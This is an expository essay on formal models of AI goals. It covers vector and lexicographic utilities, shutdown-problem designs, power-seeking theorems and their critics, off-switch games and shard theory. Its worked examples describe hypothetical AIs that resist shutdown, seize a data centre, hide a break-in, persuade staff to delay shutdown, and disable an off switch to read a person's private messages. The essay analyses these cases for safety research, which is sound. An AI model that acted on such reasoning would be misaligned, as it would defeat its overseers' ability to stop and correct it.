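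Their result concerns the full ranking of policies. A developer who only needs one policy to rank best can use a Markov reward, provided that policy picks one fixed action in each state. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a standard, because training rarely finds the best policy and a reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That is a good reason for developers to care about vectors, but the difference matters less for forecasting behaviour. On the taxi's fixed menu, giving safety twice the weight of speed leads to the same choice as putting safety first. The two rules can lead to different choices when the taxi faces gambles or new routes.

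In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that gives up continuity but keeps the other three axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern still maximises expected utility, but its utilities may be vectors, compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to agents that act over many steps, and showed that under mild conditions such an agent always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. An agent with a threshold may need to randomise, as the coin toss illustrates.

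### Forced choices between incomparable answers

Developers of language models usually reduce their objectives to a single number. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes how they combine correctness, safety, fluency and user preference into a weighted sum. Some researchers are trying to keep the dimensions separate. *LEMUR* (2026), for example, learns a separate reward model from each stream of human feedback, though for movement control rather than language.

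In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) see a problem in how developers collect the feedback. Developers typically ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them reply that the answers are incomparable. Suppose one answer is 3 points more helpful and 3 points less honest than another. A person who has to choose might give helpfulness a weight that varies slightly around one half, so she picks the more helpful answer about half the time. If one answer were 3 points better on both dimensions, she would pick it every time, whatever the weight.

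A learner that assumes a person has a single utility function will treat reversals in her choices as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show why this could matter using a game in which a robot learns a person's utility from her choices, then carries out a plan, does nothing, or defers to her. If it defers, she can approve the plan or switch the robot off. If the robot is certain what she wants and believes that she makes mistakes, it never defers, because it estimates that her decision can only make things worse. A perfectly rational person can therefore lose control of the robot because someone made her choose between options she could not rank.

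Their remedy is to let people report that options are incomparable and to have the robot learn several utilities. If the person is rational, no other action then dominates deferring. But the robot may still choose something else, because other actions may also be undominated. Forced choices weaken the case for deferring but don't always remove it, because in their model a robot that is uncertain about the person's utility may defer even when she seems to make mistakes.

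### Putting shutdown above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues also apply vectors to the shutdown problem, with three requirements. A robot must never block a shutdown when it has been told to shut down, and it must never cause one when it hasn't. Its preferences about the task and its preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

The third requirement implies that utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. The first two then require the shutdown term to depend on the instruction, so the robot earns a bonus for being off when told to be off and on when told to stay on. This bonus must exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If a task is worth up to 200 points, a bonus of 500 is enough for one task. But if blocking the shutdown lets the robot finish three tasks worth 200 points each, it gains 600 points and disobeys.

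Developers who don't know how many tasks the robot will face might therefore try an infinite bonus. But infinity plus 100 equals infinity plus 1,000, so an obedient robot could no longer tell good work from bad. A lexicographic order avoids this by keeping obedience and task scores separate. The robot first compares whether its options follow the shutdown instruction, then uses task scores only to choose among options that tie. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this meets all three requirements for any number of tasks.

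The proof assumes that the instruction is fixed before the robot acts. Thornley's version of the problem also requires that an agent not try to influence whether anyone presses the shutdown button, and a strict priority on obedience doesn't guarantee this. For example, a robot could get more work done, without disobeying, by persuading its owner to withdraw the instruction.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead uses finite weights. It gives an agent five separate utilities: deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The task utility has an upper limit, so large enough gaps between the weights can keep it below the others. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation, even if the agent has learned each utility imperfectly. But with finite weights, the agent can still trade a small chance of a violation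 for progress on the task. If disobeying loses 1,000 points and completing the task earns the maximum of 1 point, the agent will accept a 0.05% chance of disobeying in order to complete the task.

### A top priority that is never tied

An agent with strict, or lexicographic, priorities prefers an infinitesimal gain on its first dimension to a large gain on its second, as Shakerinava and colleagues note. The second dimension matters only when options tie exactly on the first. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose top rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident, so the robot might refuse to drive out for coffee.

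They argue that a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear whether the robot has followed it. In their model, each action determines with certainty whether the robot is on or off, so all obedient actions score equally on obedience. On real computers, messages can get lost and programs can fail to stop. If the highest-priority score is the probability of obeying, an AI could spend all night checking for orders, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The goal of obeying might even lead it to seek power by acquiring extra machines to receive orders more reliably.

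Developers could restore exact ties by scoring the AI's decision instead of the result. For example, they could score only whether the AI issued the stop command after reading the order. But then the top level of its objective would give the AI no reason to care whether the command worked.

Another solution is slack, which treats near-ties as ties. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who accepts a journey that takes up to 20% longer than the fastest one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) builds slack into its training methods. In one method, the agent estimates how good each action is on the first dimension, keeps every action within a set tolerance of the best, and then compares those on the second.

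They proved that this method finds a lexicographically best policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. They call this condition "quite strong", because developers generally can't know that difference in advance. With a larger tolerance, small sacrifices can add up. They proved that the total loss in the first dimension is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 could lead to a total loss of up to 1.

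Slack also makes the ranking depend on which options are available. Suppose the taxi accepts any route within 5 points of the safest one available. With all three routes open, only the back roads and the ring road qualify, and the taxi takes the ring road because it is faster. If the back roads close, the ring road becomes the safest route at 7. The motorway is now within 5 points of it, so the taxi takes the motorway. The taxi has switched to a more dangerous route because a road it wasn't going to use closed, which an agent with a fixed utility function would never do.

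### What power costs on each dimension

*Reward is enough* describes an agent that earns a reward for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, or build a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver and his co-authors meant this as a hopeful picture of how intelligence could arise from a simple goal. Vamplew and colleagues thought it strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser and recommended separate dimensions for things like safety and ethics.

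Adding dimensions doesn't by itself remove the reason to seek power. More computing power often lets an AI work both faster and more accurately. If gaining resources raises at least one score and lowers none, it Pareto-dominates going without them. Both a weighted sum with positive weights and a lexicographic order then favour taking the resources. An AI scored on ten kinds of engineering output would have about as much reason to seek computing power as an AI scored on one.

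Thorstad's bank example relies on a dimension on which taking power lowers an AI's score, such as respect for the law. Suppose that taking power would add G points to the AI's task score and subtract H points from its score for respecting the law, and that one point of respect for the law is worth w task points. The AI refuses to take power if w is greater than G/H.

Thorstad's reply works only if w exceeds G/H for the largest gain within the AI's reach. If the task score has an upper limit, one sufficiently large weight is enough. The prediction of power-seeking holds only if w is too low or G can grow until it outweighs any fixed w. Thorstad calls these conditions catastrophic underweighting and rapid swamping. Under a lexicographic order, the size of the gain makes no difference. If the law comes first, the AI refuses any gain that reduces lawfulness, and if the task comes first, no loss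 of lawfulness makes it refuse.

Thorstad says that he may sometimes bend his scruples but wouldn't abandon them, "even for great instrumental gain". That sounds more like a high weight or a threshold than a strict priority. Whether training would give an AI similar weights is an empirical question. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had more than one goal, but the balance between them was wrong. Thorstad points out that this system was very simple, and he expects broader training to make such errors rarer and smaller. That may be right, but his reply then depends on training setting the weights well, and having several goals doesn't guarantee that it will.

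### The simulation-running AI

Suppose the firm's AI has one score for obedience and another for the simulations it expects to finish over the month. Overriding the shutdown lowers its obedience score by 1 point, and seizing the data centre as well lowers it by 5. The risk of discovery is 30%.

| Option | Obedience | Expected simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on with its work | −1 | 100 |
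| Take the extra computing | −5 | 700 |

No option dominates another, so Pareto dominance alone allows all three. The other rules give definite answers:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, a point of obedience worth less than 140 simulations | Take the computing |
| Weighted sum, a point of obedience worth more than 140 simulations | Accept |
| Threshold, at most 1 point of disobedience | Carry on |
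| Lexicographic, obedience first | Accept |
| Lexicographic, simulations first | Take the computing |

If the data centre were bigger and the expected gain rose to 70,000 simulations, the AI would refuse only if it valued a point of obedience at more than 14,000 simulations. The AI that puts obedience first would accept the shutdown either way. But if the AI found idle machines that no instruction covered, using them would not reduce its obedience, so it would take them under either lexicographic order or any positive weights.

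The design of Benavoli and colleagues gives top priority only to the shutdown instruction, so the AI would judge theft by its effect on the task. Suppose that breaking into the data centre early in the evening lets the AI finish 40 simulations by midnight instead of 10, but that being discovered would leave it with none. It breaks in if the risk of discovery is below 75%, then shuts down at midnight as instructed. Unlike Thornley's neutral AI, it has a reason to avoid an early shutdown, because it would finish fewer simulations. This makes it easier to deter, but it would also lead the AI to try to hide the break-in and persuade the staff to postpone the midnight shutdown.

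## Probability distributions over utility functions

The sets of utility functions that represent preferential gaps carry no probabilities. If we attach a probability to each function, we get a distribution over utility functions. Researchers use such distributions to describe three different things:

- An observer's ignorance. The agent has one utility function, but the observer doesn't know which.
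- The agent's own uncertainty. The agent doesn't know what it should maximise, and it may be able to find out.
- Random variation in choices. In a random utility model, each choice maximises a utility that varies randomly around a mean, so the agent may choose differently when it meets the same options again.

A probability distribution over utility functions can describe an observer's uncertainty about an AI's goals, even if the AI's utility function never changes. Similarly, a doctor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient is allergic to penicillin expects him to react to every dose or to none, rather than to one in five. A distribution used this way doesn't replace the model of an AI with a fixed utility function, but it matters here because the best-known attempts to prove that AI would seek power rely on such distributions.

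### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent receives the reward of its current state, then takes an action that determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. Each reward counts γ times as much as it would have one step earlier, where γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

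They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total reward from following an optimal policy for R, starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, so power stays finite as γ approaches 1.

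Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An AI that shuts down stays in the shutdown state for good, so its power there is the average of one such number, 1/2. An AI that can move to any of three end states, and stay there, will choose the one with the highest reward. Its power is the average of the highest of three such numbers, 3/4.

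A different distribution can reverse the answer. If the observer is certain that the agent wants only to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that staying on gives more power for most distributions and is the best choice for most reward functions.

### What "most" means

A permutation of a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but changes which states receive them. Turner and colleagues compare two actions by counting how many permutations of a reward function favour each. The first action tends to be optimal over the second if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first as favour the second.

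Suppose an AI can end up in the shutdown state or in one of three other end states, A, B and C, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so it is the best outcome for the AI in a quarter of cases. The probability is also one in four if the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, because each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

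The general proof starts with any assignment in which shutdown is best and swaps the rewards of shutdown and A, which makes A best. Each assignment that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours A, so at least as many assignments favour A as favour shutdown. Here, six assignments favour shutdown, six favour A, and the other twelve favour B or C. Having more reachable options helps because one of them is best in at least as many assignments as shutdown, and the rest are best in additional assignments.

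For a general γ, the theorem requires that the part of the world that one action opens up contain a copy of the part that the other opens up. For agents that care only about long-run average reward, comparing the states where they can end up is enough. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one game-over screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's own scoring.

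The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Power is an average across reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can raise it, whereas each reward function counts equally towards the share for which an action is optimal.

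Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such policies would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledged that their comparison gives each permutation of a reward function equal weight, while designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and others later extended the results towards trained agents.

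### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looked for a version of the result that doesn't depend on rewards and discount rates. The paper uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices that lead to a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and an observer knows almost nothing about its utility function. The observer's probability distribution over utility functions is symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. The distribution also doesn't rule out any region of possible functions, and it gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

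For Tarsney, an agent's power depends on which lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. One position can offer more power than another in four senses:

| What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it over the weaker one |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and more | More than half the time |
| The weaker one's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Almost always |
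| As in the first row, but only after some outcomes swap places | At least half the time |
| As in the second row, but only after some outcomes swap places | More than half the time |

Survival roughly fits the first row, because a dead agent has only one lottery left and a living one could usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing. Money and computing power come closer to the second row, if they help with any goal at all. In the third row, the agent may have no more than an even chance of choosing the stronger position, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen it anyway.

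Most real choices fit none of the rows, since each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proved that no ranking can fill all the gaps. His proof covers any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, the choice is between these positions:

- Veto: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- Boost: the agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have 1/6.

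An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0, so it expects a utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so it expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Random agents will therefore nearly always take the veto if nearly all of them are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions can be symmetric, so an observer has to know something else about the agents' goals to predict their choice.

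This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power is worth 1 to both kinds of agent, and no position is worth more. By continuity, nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much. But the risk an agent would take to get it depends on what the agent already has. If failure means getting the worst outcome, the agent that is hard to please would give up the boost for any chance of absolute power above 50%, while the agent that is easy to please would never give up the veto. Tarsney therefore expects power to be a better guide to AI systems that have a good chance of near-total control than to systems surrounded by rivals, for which seeking power has serious drawbacks.

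One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. If the friends want different things and won't give way, each one's power comes at least partly at the others' expense.

### Random desires with little bias towards power

J. Dmitri Gallow gave a more sceptical treatment in *Instrumental Divergence*, which considers a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. The paper assumes that each complete way the world could go has the same expected value to Sia, that its actual value is equally likely to be a given distance above or below that, and that these values are independent of one another. Gallow proved that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even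 if the first preserves Sia and the second destroys it.

Gallow's result doesn't contradict the earlier count. Shutdown beats A in 12 of the 24 assignments, and likewise B and C, but it beats all three at once in only six. With more than two options, an act can win half of its pairwise contests and still rarely be the best of all. Gallow found three biases of this kind:

- Sia favours acts that leave less to chance, at least if its desires follow a bell curve. A gamble over many outcomes averages their values, so it seldom comes out on top (or at the bottom).
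- In many simple decisions, Sia tends to keep its present desires, because new ones might lead it to choose something it now likes less.
- Sia favours acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's, with ten prizes in all. Only one plan in ten takes the first prize, so nine times in ten Sia waits.

A bias toward options that leave more choices open can lead Sia to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so Sia will probably play. The biases can also conflict, as when new technology opens up choices but may make the future harder to predict.

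In the online discussion of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a defender of instrumental convergence described a world in which an agent can change its surroundings directly or improve its technology first. The defender expected most random goals to favour improving technology early. Gallow answered that there might be more plans that start with technology, but that they would also be less predictable, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The defender replied that comparing individual plans was the wrong test. Suppose an agent can make a million small changes to the world, or first spend one step on technology that makes every later change ten times as large. A particular plan that starts with technology may have an even chance of being better than a particular plan that doesn't, but the best plan for almost every random goal could still start with technology. To exclude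 both of Gallow's effects, the defender proposed a fully predictable world with the same number of actions either way, and still expected technology to come first.

That expectation is right only if goals have some structure. If each complete history has its own independent value, and equally many histories start with each action, then the best history is equally likely to start with any of those actions. Technology helps when an agent cares about something that bigger changes can improve, such as the final state of the world. Turner and colleagues restrict goals in roughly this way by attaching rewards to states. Gallow doesn't, because a real agent might also care about how it reaches a state. Not knowing an agent's goals isn't enough to justify the restriction.

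### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad objects to counting states at all. He adds Dreamland to Turner and colleagues' model. Dreamland is a network of harmless states that an AI can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep, for example.

Adding nine Dreamland states to shutdown, A, B and C gives 13 end states. If their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland 69% of the time (9/13), is A, B or C 23% of the time, and is shutdown 8% of the time. Most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, and developers could remove the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland.

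A defender could say that an intelligent agent would see the nine states as nearly the same. If they all share one reward, Dreamland is best only a fifth of the time. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the original argument, because the count now depends on which differences the AI cares about. If the AI sees counting sheep as similar to being off, we can't infer its attitude to shutdown from shutdown being a single state.

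This objection refutes the count, but part of Tarsney's argument still holds. If the AI can stay on tonight and still shut down or enter Dreamland tomorrow, staying on keeps every option open, however many states Dreamland has. An agent that cares only about final outcomes therefore loses nothing by waiting. But it may also gain nothing, in which case a small disadvantage to waiting, or a slight wish to do as people ask, is enough to make it shut down.

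Thorstad also argues that the theorems support the wrong step in the case for catastrophe. An AI's tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't easily stop it from disempowering them, but not why it would try to. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an AI that wanted to save the whales would want power. Gallow suggests that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

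Thorstad's last objection is that counting permutations of an agent's utility function doesn't show how dangerous the agent is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most permutations of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more dangerous than before. Likewise, an AI that learns its values from training, even imperfectly, doesn't get them by a random draw from the permutations of its utility function.

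Tarsney had responded to *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of this critique. He agreed that the existing theorems make narrow assumptions about goals and environments, and designed his own framework to avoid some of them. He argues that if agents with random goals tend to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident, before they deploy an AI, that training has removed the tendency. He adds that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

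Thorstad has the stronger argument in this exchange about what the theorems alone can establish. A commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces. People have to study trained systems to find out whether that distribution favours power.

Turner came to share some of these doubts. He concluded that he had wrongly assumed a trained AI would try to maximise the reward used in training, and he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems. He still thought the theorems could be informative about an AI that plans with its own utility function. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) found no good evidence that future language models would pose an existential risk unless someone directed them towards a large-scale task. He remained worried about people building AI agents and giving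 them such tasks, about misuse by states, and about the concentration of power in automated systems and their owners.

### An AI that is unsure what to maximise

An agent's uncertainty about its goal usually makes no difference to what it does. The agent can average the possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and maximise the result as if it were certain. This stops being true when the agent can learn more about its goal before it acts.

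In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this case with a game like the one Benavoli and colleagues used. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what she wants. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for her decision.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 40 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −60. She knows which value is correct and chooses rationally.

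| Robot's move | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28 |

The robot waits. It gains 18 over acting at once, which is the expected harm that she would prevent, and 28 over switching itself off, which is the expected benefit of a good plan. In general, its incentive to wait is the smaller of these two gains, so it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or harmful.

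The robot benefits from waiting only if her decision carries information. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield an average somewhere between 0 and 10, and the robot would do better to act. For a maximiser with a settled goal, the off switch is much like this random one, because it might interrupt the maximiser for no good reason.

A robot that is uncertain about a person's utility function may still seek power. If it expects to learn what she wants before it has to choose, it values a position by the best it could then do for her, averaged over her possible utility functions. This is almost the power formula of Turner and colleagues, except that the probabilities are the robot's own beliefs about her utility function. The robot therefore has a reason to keep options open and gather resources on her behalf, even while it leaves her off switch alone.

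### When the robot stops deferring

The robot takes human mistakes into account. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 28 × (1 − e) − 18 × e, or 28 − 46e. This exceeds 10, the value of acting without waiting, as long as e is below about 39%.

Now suppose the robot has learned more and is 99% sure that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 39, and waiting is worth 39.6 − 40.2e, where e is the chance that the person errs. The robot defers only if that chance is less than about 1.5%. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would act at once given any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot also defers less as it becomes more confident, whether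 or not the confidence is justified.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In their main model of human error, a person allows a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means noisier choices. If β is 20, she approves a plan worth 40 about 88% of the time and one worth −60 about 5% of the time. She errs mostly when little is at stake. This is a simple case of random variation in a person's choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

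*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. First, it might not value learning. Free information never lowers the expected utility of a standard maximiser, but an agent with a different attitude to risk may prefer not to receive it. Second, an AI that values learning might not be certain to learn what people want. A person might approve a plan she misunderstands, and the AI would then learn as much about her misunderstanding as about her preferences.

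*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an AI with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, investigate, and only then decide. In the earlier example of the robot that is 70% sure, suppose that the person errs 10% of the time but that reading her private messages would mislead the robot only 5% of the time. The robot then disables the switch and reads the messages, because doing so is worth 25.7 and waiting for her is worth 23.4. A robot that was better at investigating would have an even stronger incentive to do this.

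### The simulation-running AI

Suppose the firm doesn't know which utility function its AI has, but gives a 50% probability to the function that penalises overriding a shutdown and taking computing power, 30% to the one with a target of at least 100 simulations, and 20% to the simple count. If the risk of discovery is 30%, an AI with the first function accepts the shutdown, one with the second carries on, and one with the third takes over the data centre. So the firm should give a takeover a 20% probability.

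If the firm repeats the same situation on ten nights, the chance of at least one takeover attempt is still 20%, because an AI with the simple count would try on the first night. If the AI's choices instead varied randomly, with an independent 20% chance of an attempt each night, the probability would be 89%. Good behaviour on the first night is also more informative if the AI's utility function is fixed, because it rules out the simple count. It doesn't rule out the target of 100 simulations, and an AI with that target would still attempt a takeover if the risk of discovery fell below 2%.

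Counting states would not give the firm better probabilities. If each of the three options leads to one end state with an independent random reward, the AI takes over with probability 1/3. If we count eight things it could do with the stolen machines as separate end states, the probability rises to 80%, although the AI has not changed.

Suppose the AI is unsure what the firm wants. It thinks carrying on past midnight has an 80% chance of being worth 100 to the firm, because the staff forgot to cancel the shutdown, and a 20% chance of being worth −300, because they need the machines off for repairs. Carrying on without asking is worth 20 on average, accepting the shutdown is worth 0, and asking a well-informed member of staff is worth 80, so the AI asks and accepts the answer.

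If nobody is there to ask, it continues. It would shut down only if it treated the schedule itself as evidence that the staff meant what they ordered, and therefore estimated the chance of harm at more than 25%.

Whether the AI takes over the data centre depends on which utility functions it considers. If some of them give great weight to the neighbour's property, it has a reason to ask first. But suppose it is unsure only how much the firm values each simulation, and more simulations are better under every function it considers. The takeover is then better under all of them, so the AI has nothing to learn from the staff about whether to do it, and it has a reason not to ask because they might stop it by mistake.

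## Decision influences that depend on context

The models described so far give an agent one or more rankings that it carries from one situation to the next. In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, who had led the work on power-seeking theorems, proposed shard theory, which doesn't need such a ranking. A shard, or decision influence, is a learned computation that pushes behaviour in some direction when certain contexts activate it. A 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP with Pope covered whether superhuman AI will be a coherent optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

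### How a reward creates an influence

The overview *Shard Theory* (2022) uses the example of a baby who moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The sugar activates his innate reward circuitry, which strengthens the computations that ran just before. One of them might make him reach for any bright red disc in the middle of his view. That computation is more likely to run when he next sees a red disc, and it grows stronger each time it leads to another lollipop.

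Influences can combine. If crying brings a lollipop close enough for the baby to see and grab, the reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing. The reward circuitry doesn't separate the computations that helped from those that didn't, so it also strengthens some useless twitches, which fade because they don't reliably lead to sugar. Many things that do accompany sugar can come to influence the child's decisions too. Later, when the child can picture places he isn't looking at, the same influence can lead him to plan a trip to the next room for a lollipop.

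*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, and it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

Most situations activate several influences at once, and their combined push settles what the agent does. Shard theorists have not agreed on an equation for this, but the simplest version is a weighted sum:

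S(a, c) = g₁(c) × p₁(a) + g₂(c) × p₂(a) + …

Here p₁(a) is how hard the first influence pushes for action a when fully active, and g₁(c) is how strongly context c activates it, from 0 to 1. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a girl is playing a game with a friend in the kitchen and knows there is a lollipop on the shelf. One influence, with a strength of 10, pushes her to fetch it. Another, with a strength of 8, pushes her to keep playing, and her friend's company activates this second influence at a level of 0.6.

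| Where the lollipop is | Activation of the lollipop influence | Total for fetching | Total for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 0.9 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Behind a cupboard door | 0.3 | 3 | 4.8 |

She fetches the lollipop if she can see it and stays if she can't. She knows the same facts in both cases and the lollipop would taste the same, so a change in her beliefs doesn't explain the reversal.

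### Context as an input to a utility function

We could also describe the girl with a utility function that takes context as an input and assigns the lollipop a value of 9 when it is visible and 3 when it is hidden. For single choices, the two models differ only in description. A function that can take any value in any context can fit any pattern of behaviour, much like the function that gives a point for each step that follows a given policy.

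The models predict different behavior when an agent can affect which contexts it will meet. An agent with a utility function over outcomes and contexts applies one ranking in every context, so it has no reason to give anything up to restrict its own later choices, unless someone else is reacting to them. An agent made of shards judges the future by whichever influences are currently active. With the lollipop out of sight, the girl might ask her friend to keep the cupboard shut, then jump up and take the lollipop if the door swings open. *Shard Theory* describes people who alternate in this way between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar.

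Shard theory also makes a claim about how a network makes decisions. If it is right, researchers should be able to find separate influences inside the network and weaken them one at a time. A utility function that only summarises choices doesn't imply this.

The overview plays down the contrast between shards and a utility function, describing shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent with limited computing power. Each shard holds one term of a function that is too big to store whole. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave much like a maximiser of the blended function, though the shards in real agents may not negotiate that well.

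### Reward as a cause and not a goal

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, which makes it easy to assume that a trained agent wants reward. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He had in mind policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights after it acts. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the change to each weight is:

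learning rate × reward × the rate at which raising that weight raises the log-probability of the action taken

A high reward makes the preceding actions more likely in similar situations. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The reward is a number in the training formula, and the network may never receive it as an input.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at those moments are mostly about rubbish, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot later works out that it could press the button itself. Turner argued that it would have no motive to do so, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward. If the robot plans ahead, it has a reason to avoid pressing the button, since doing so would strengthen button-pressing and lead it to collect less rubbish.

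One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one in a room, training also favours agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it above all else.

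The argument does not cover every algorithm. Value iteration works backwards from each rewarding state to find the best route there from everywhere else, so an agent using it would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner suspected that whether reward is the target depends on how much of an agent's computation is explicit search when it acts. How much an agent searches seems a better question than whether reinforcement learning in general produces reward-seekers.

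### The cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, made an early attempt to find competing influences inside a network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes their study of a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something its designers did not intend.

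The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances correctly predicted whether it would do so 82.4% of the time, making more than a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese" would.

One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after the team controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that valued cheese and disliked long walks would care about the number of steps, but it would have no reason to care how close the cheese looked through a wall. The network resembled the girl in the kitchen in that it was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese looked close.

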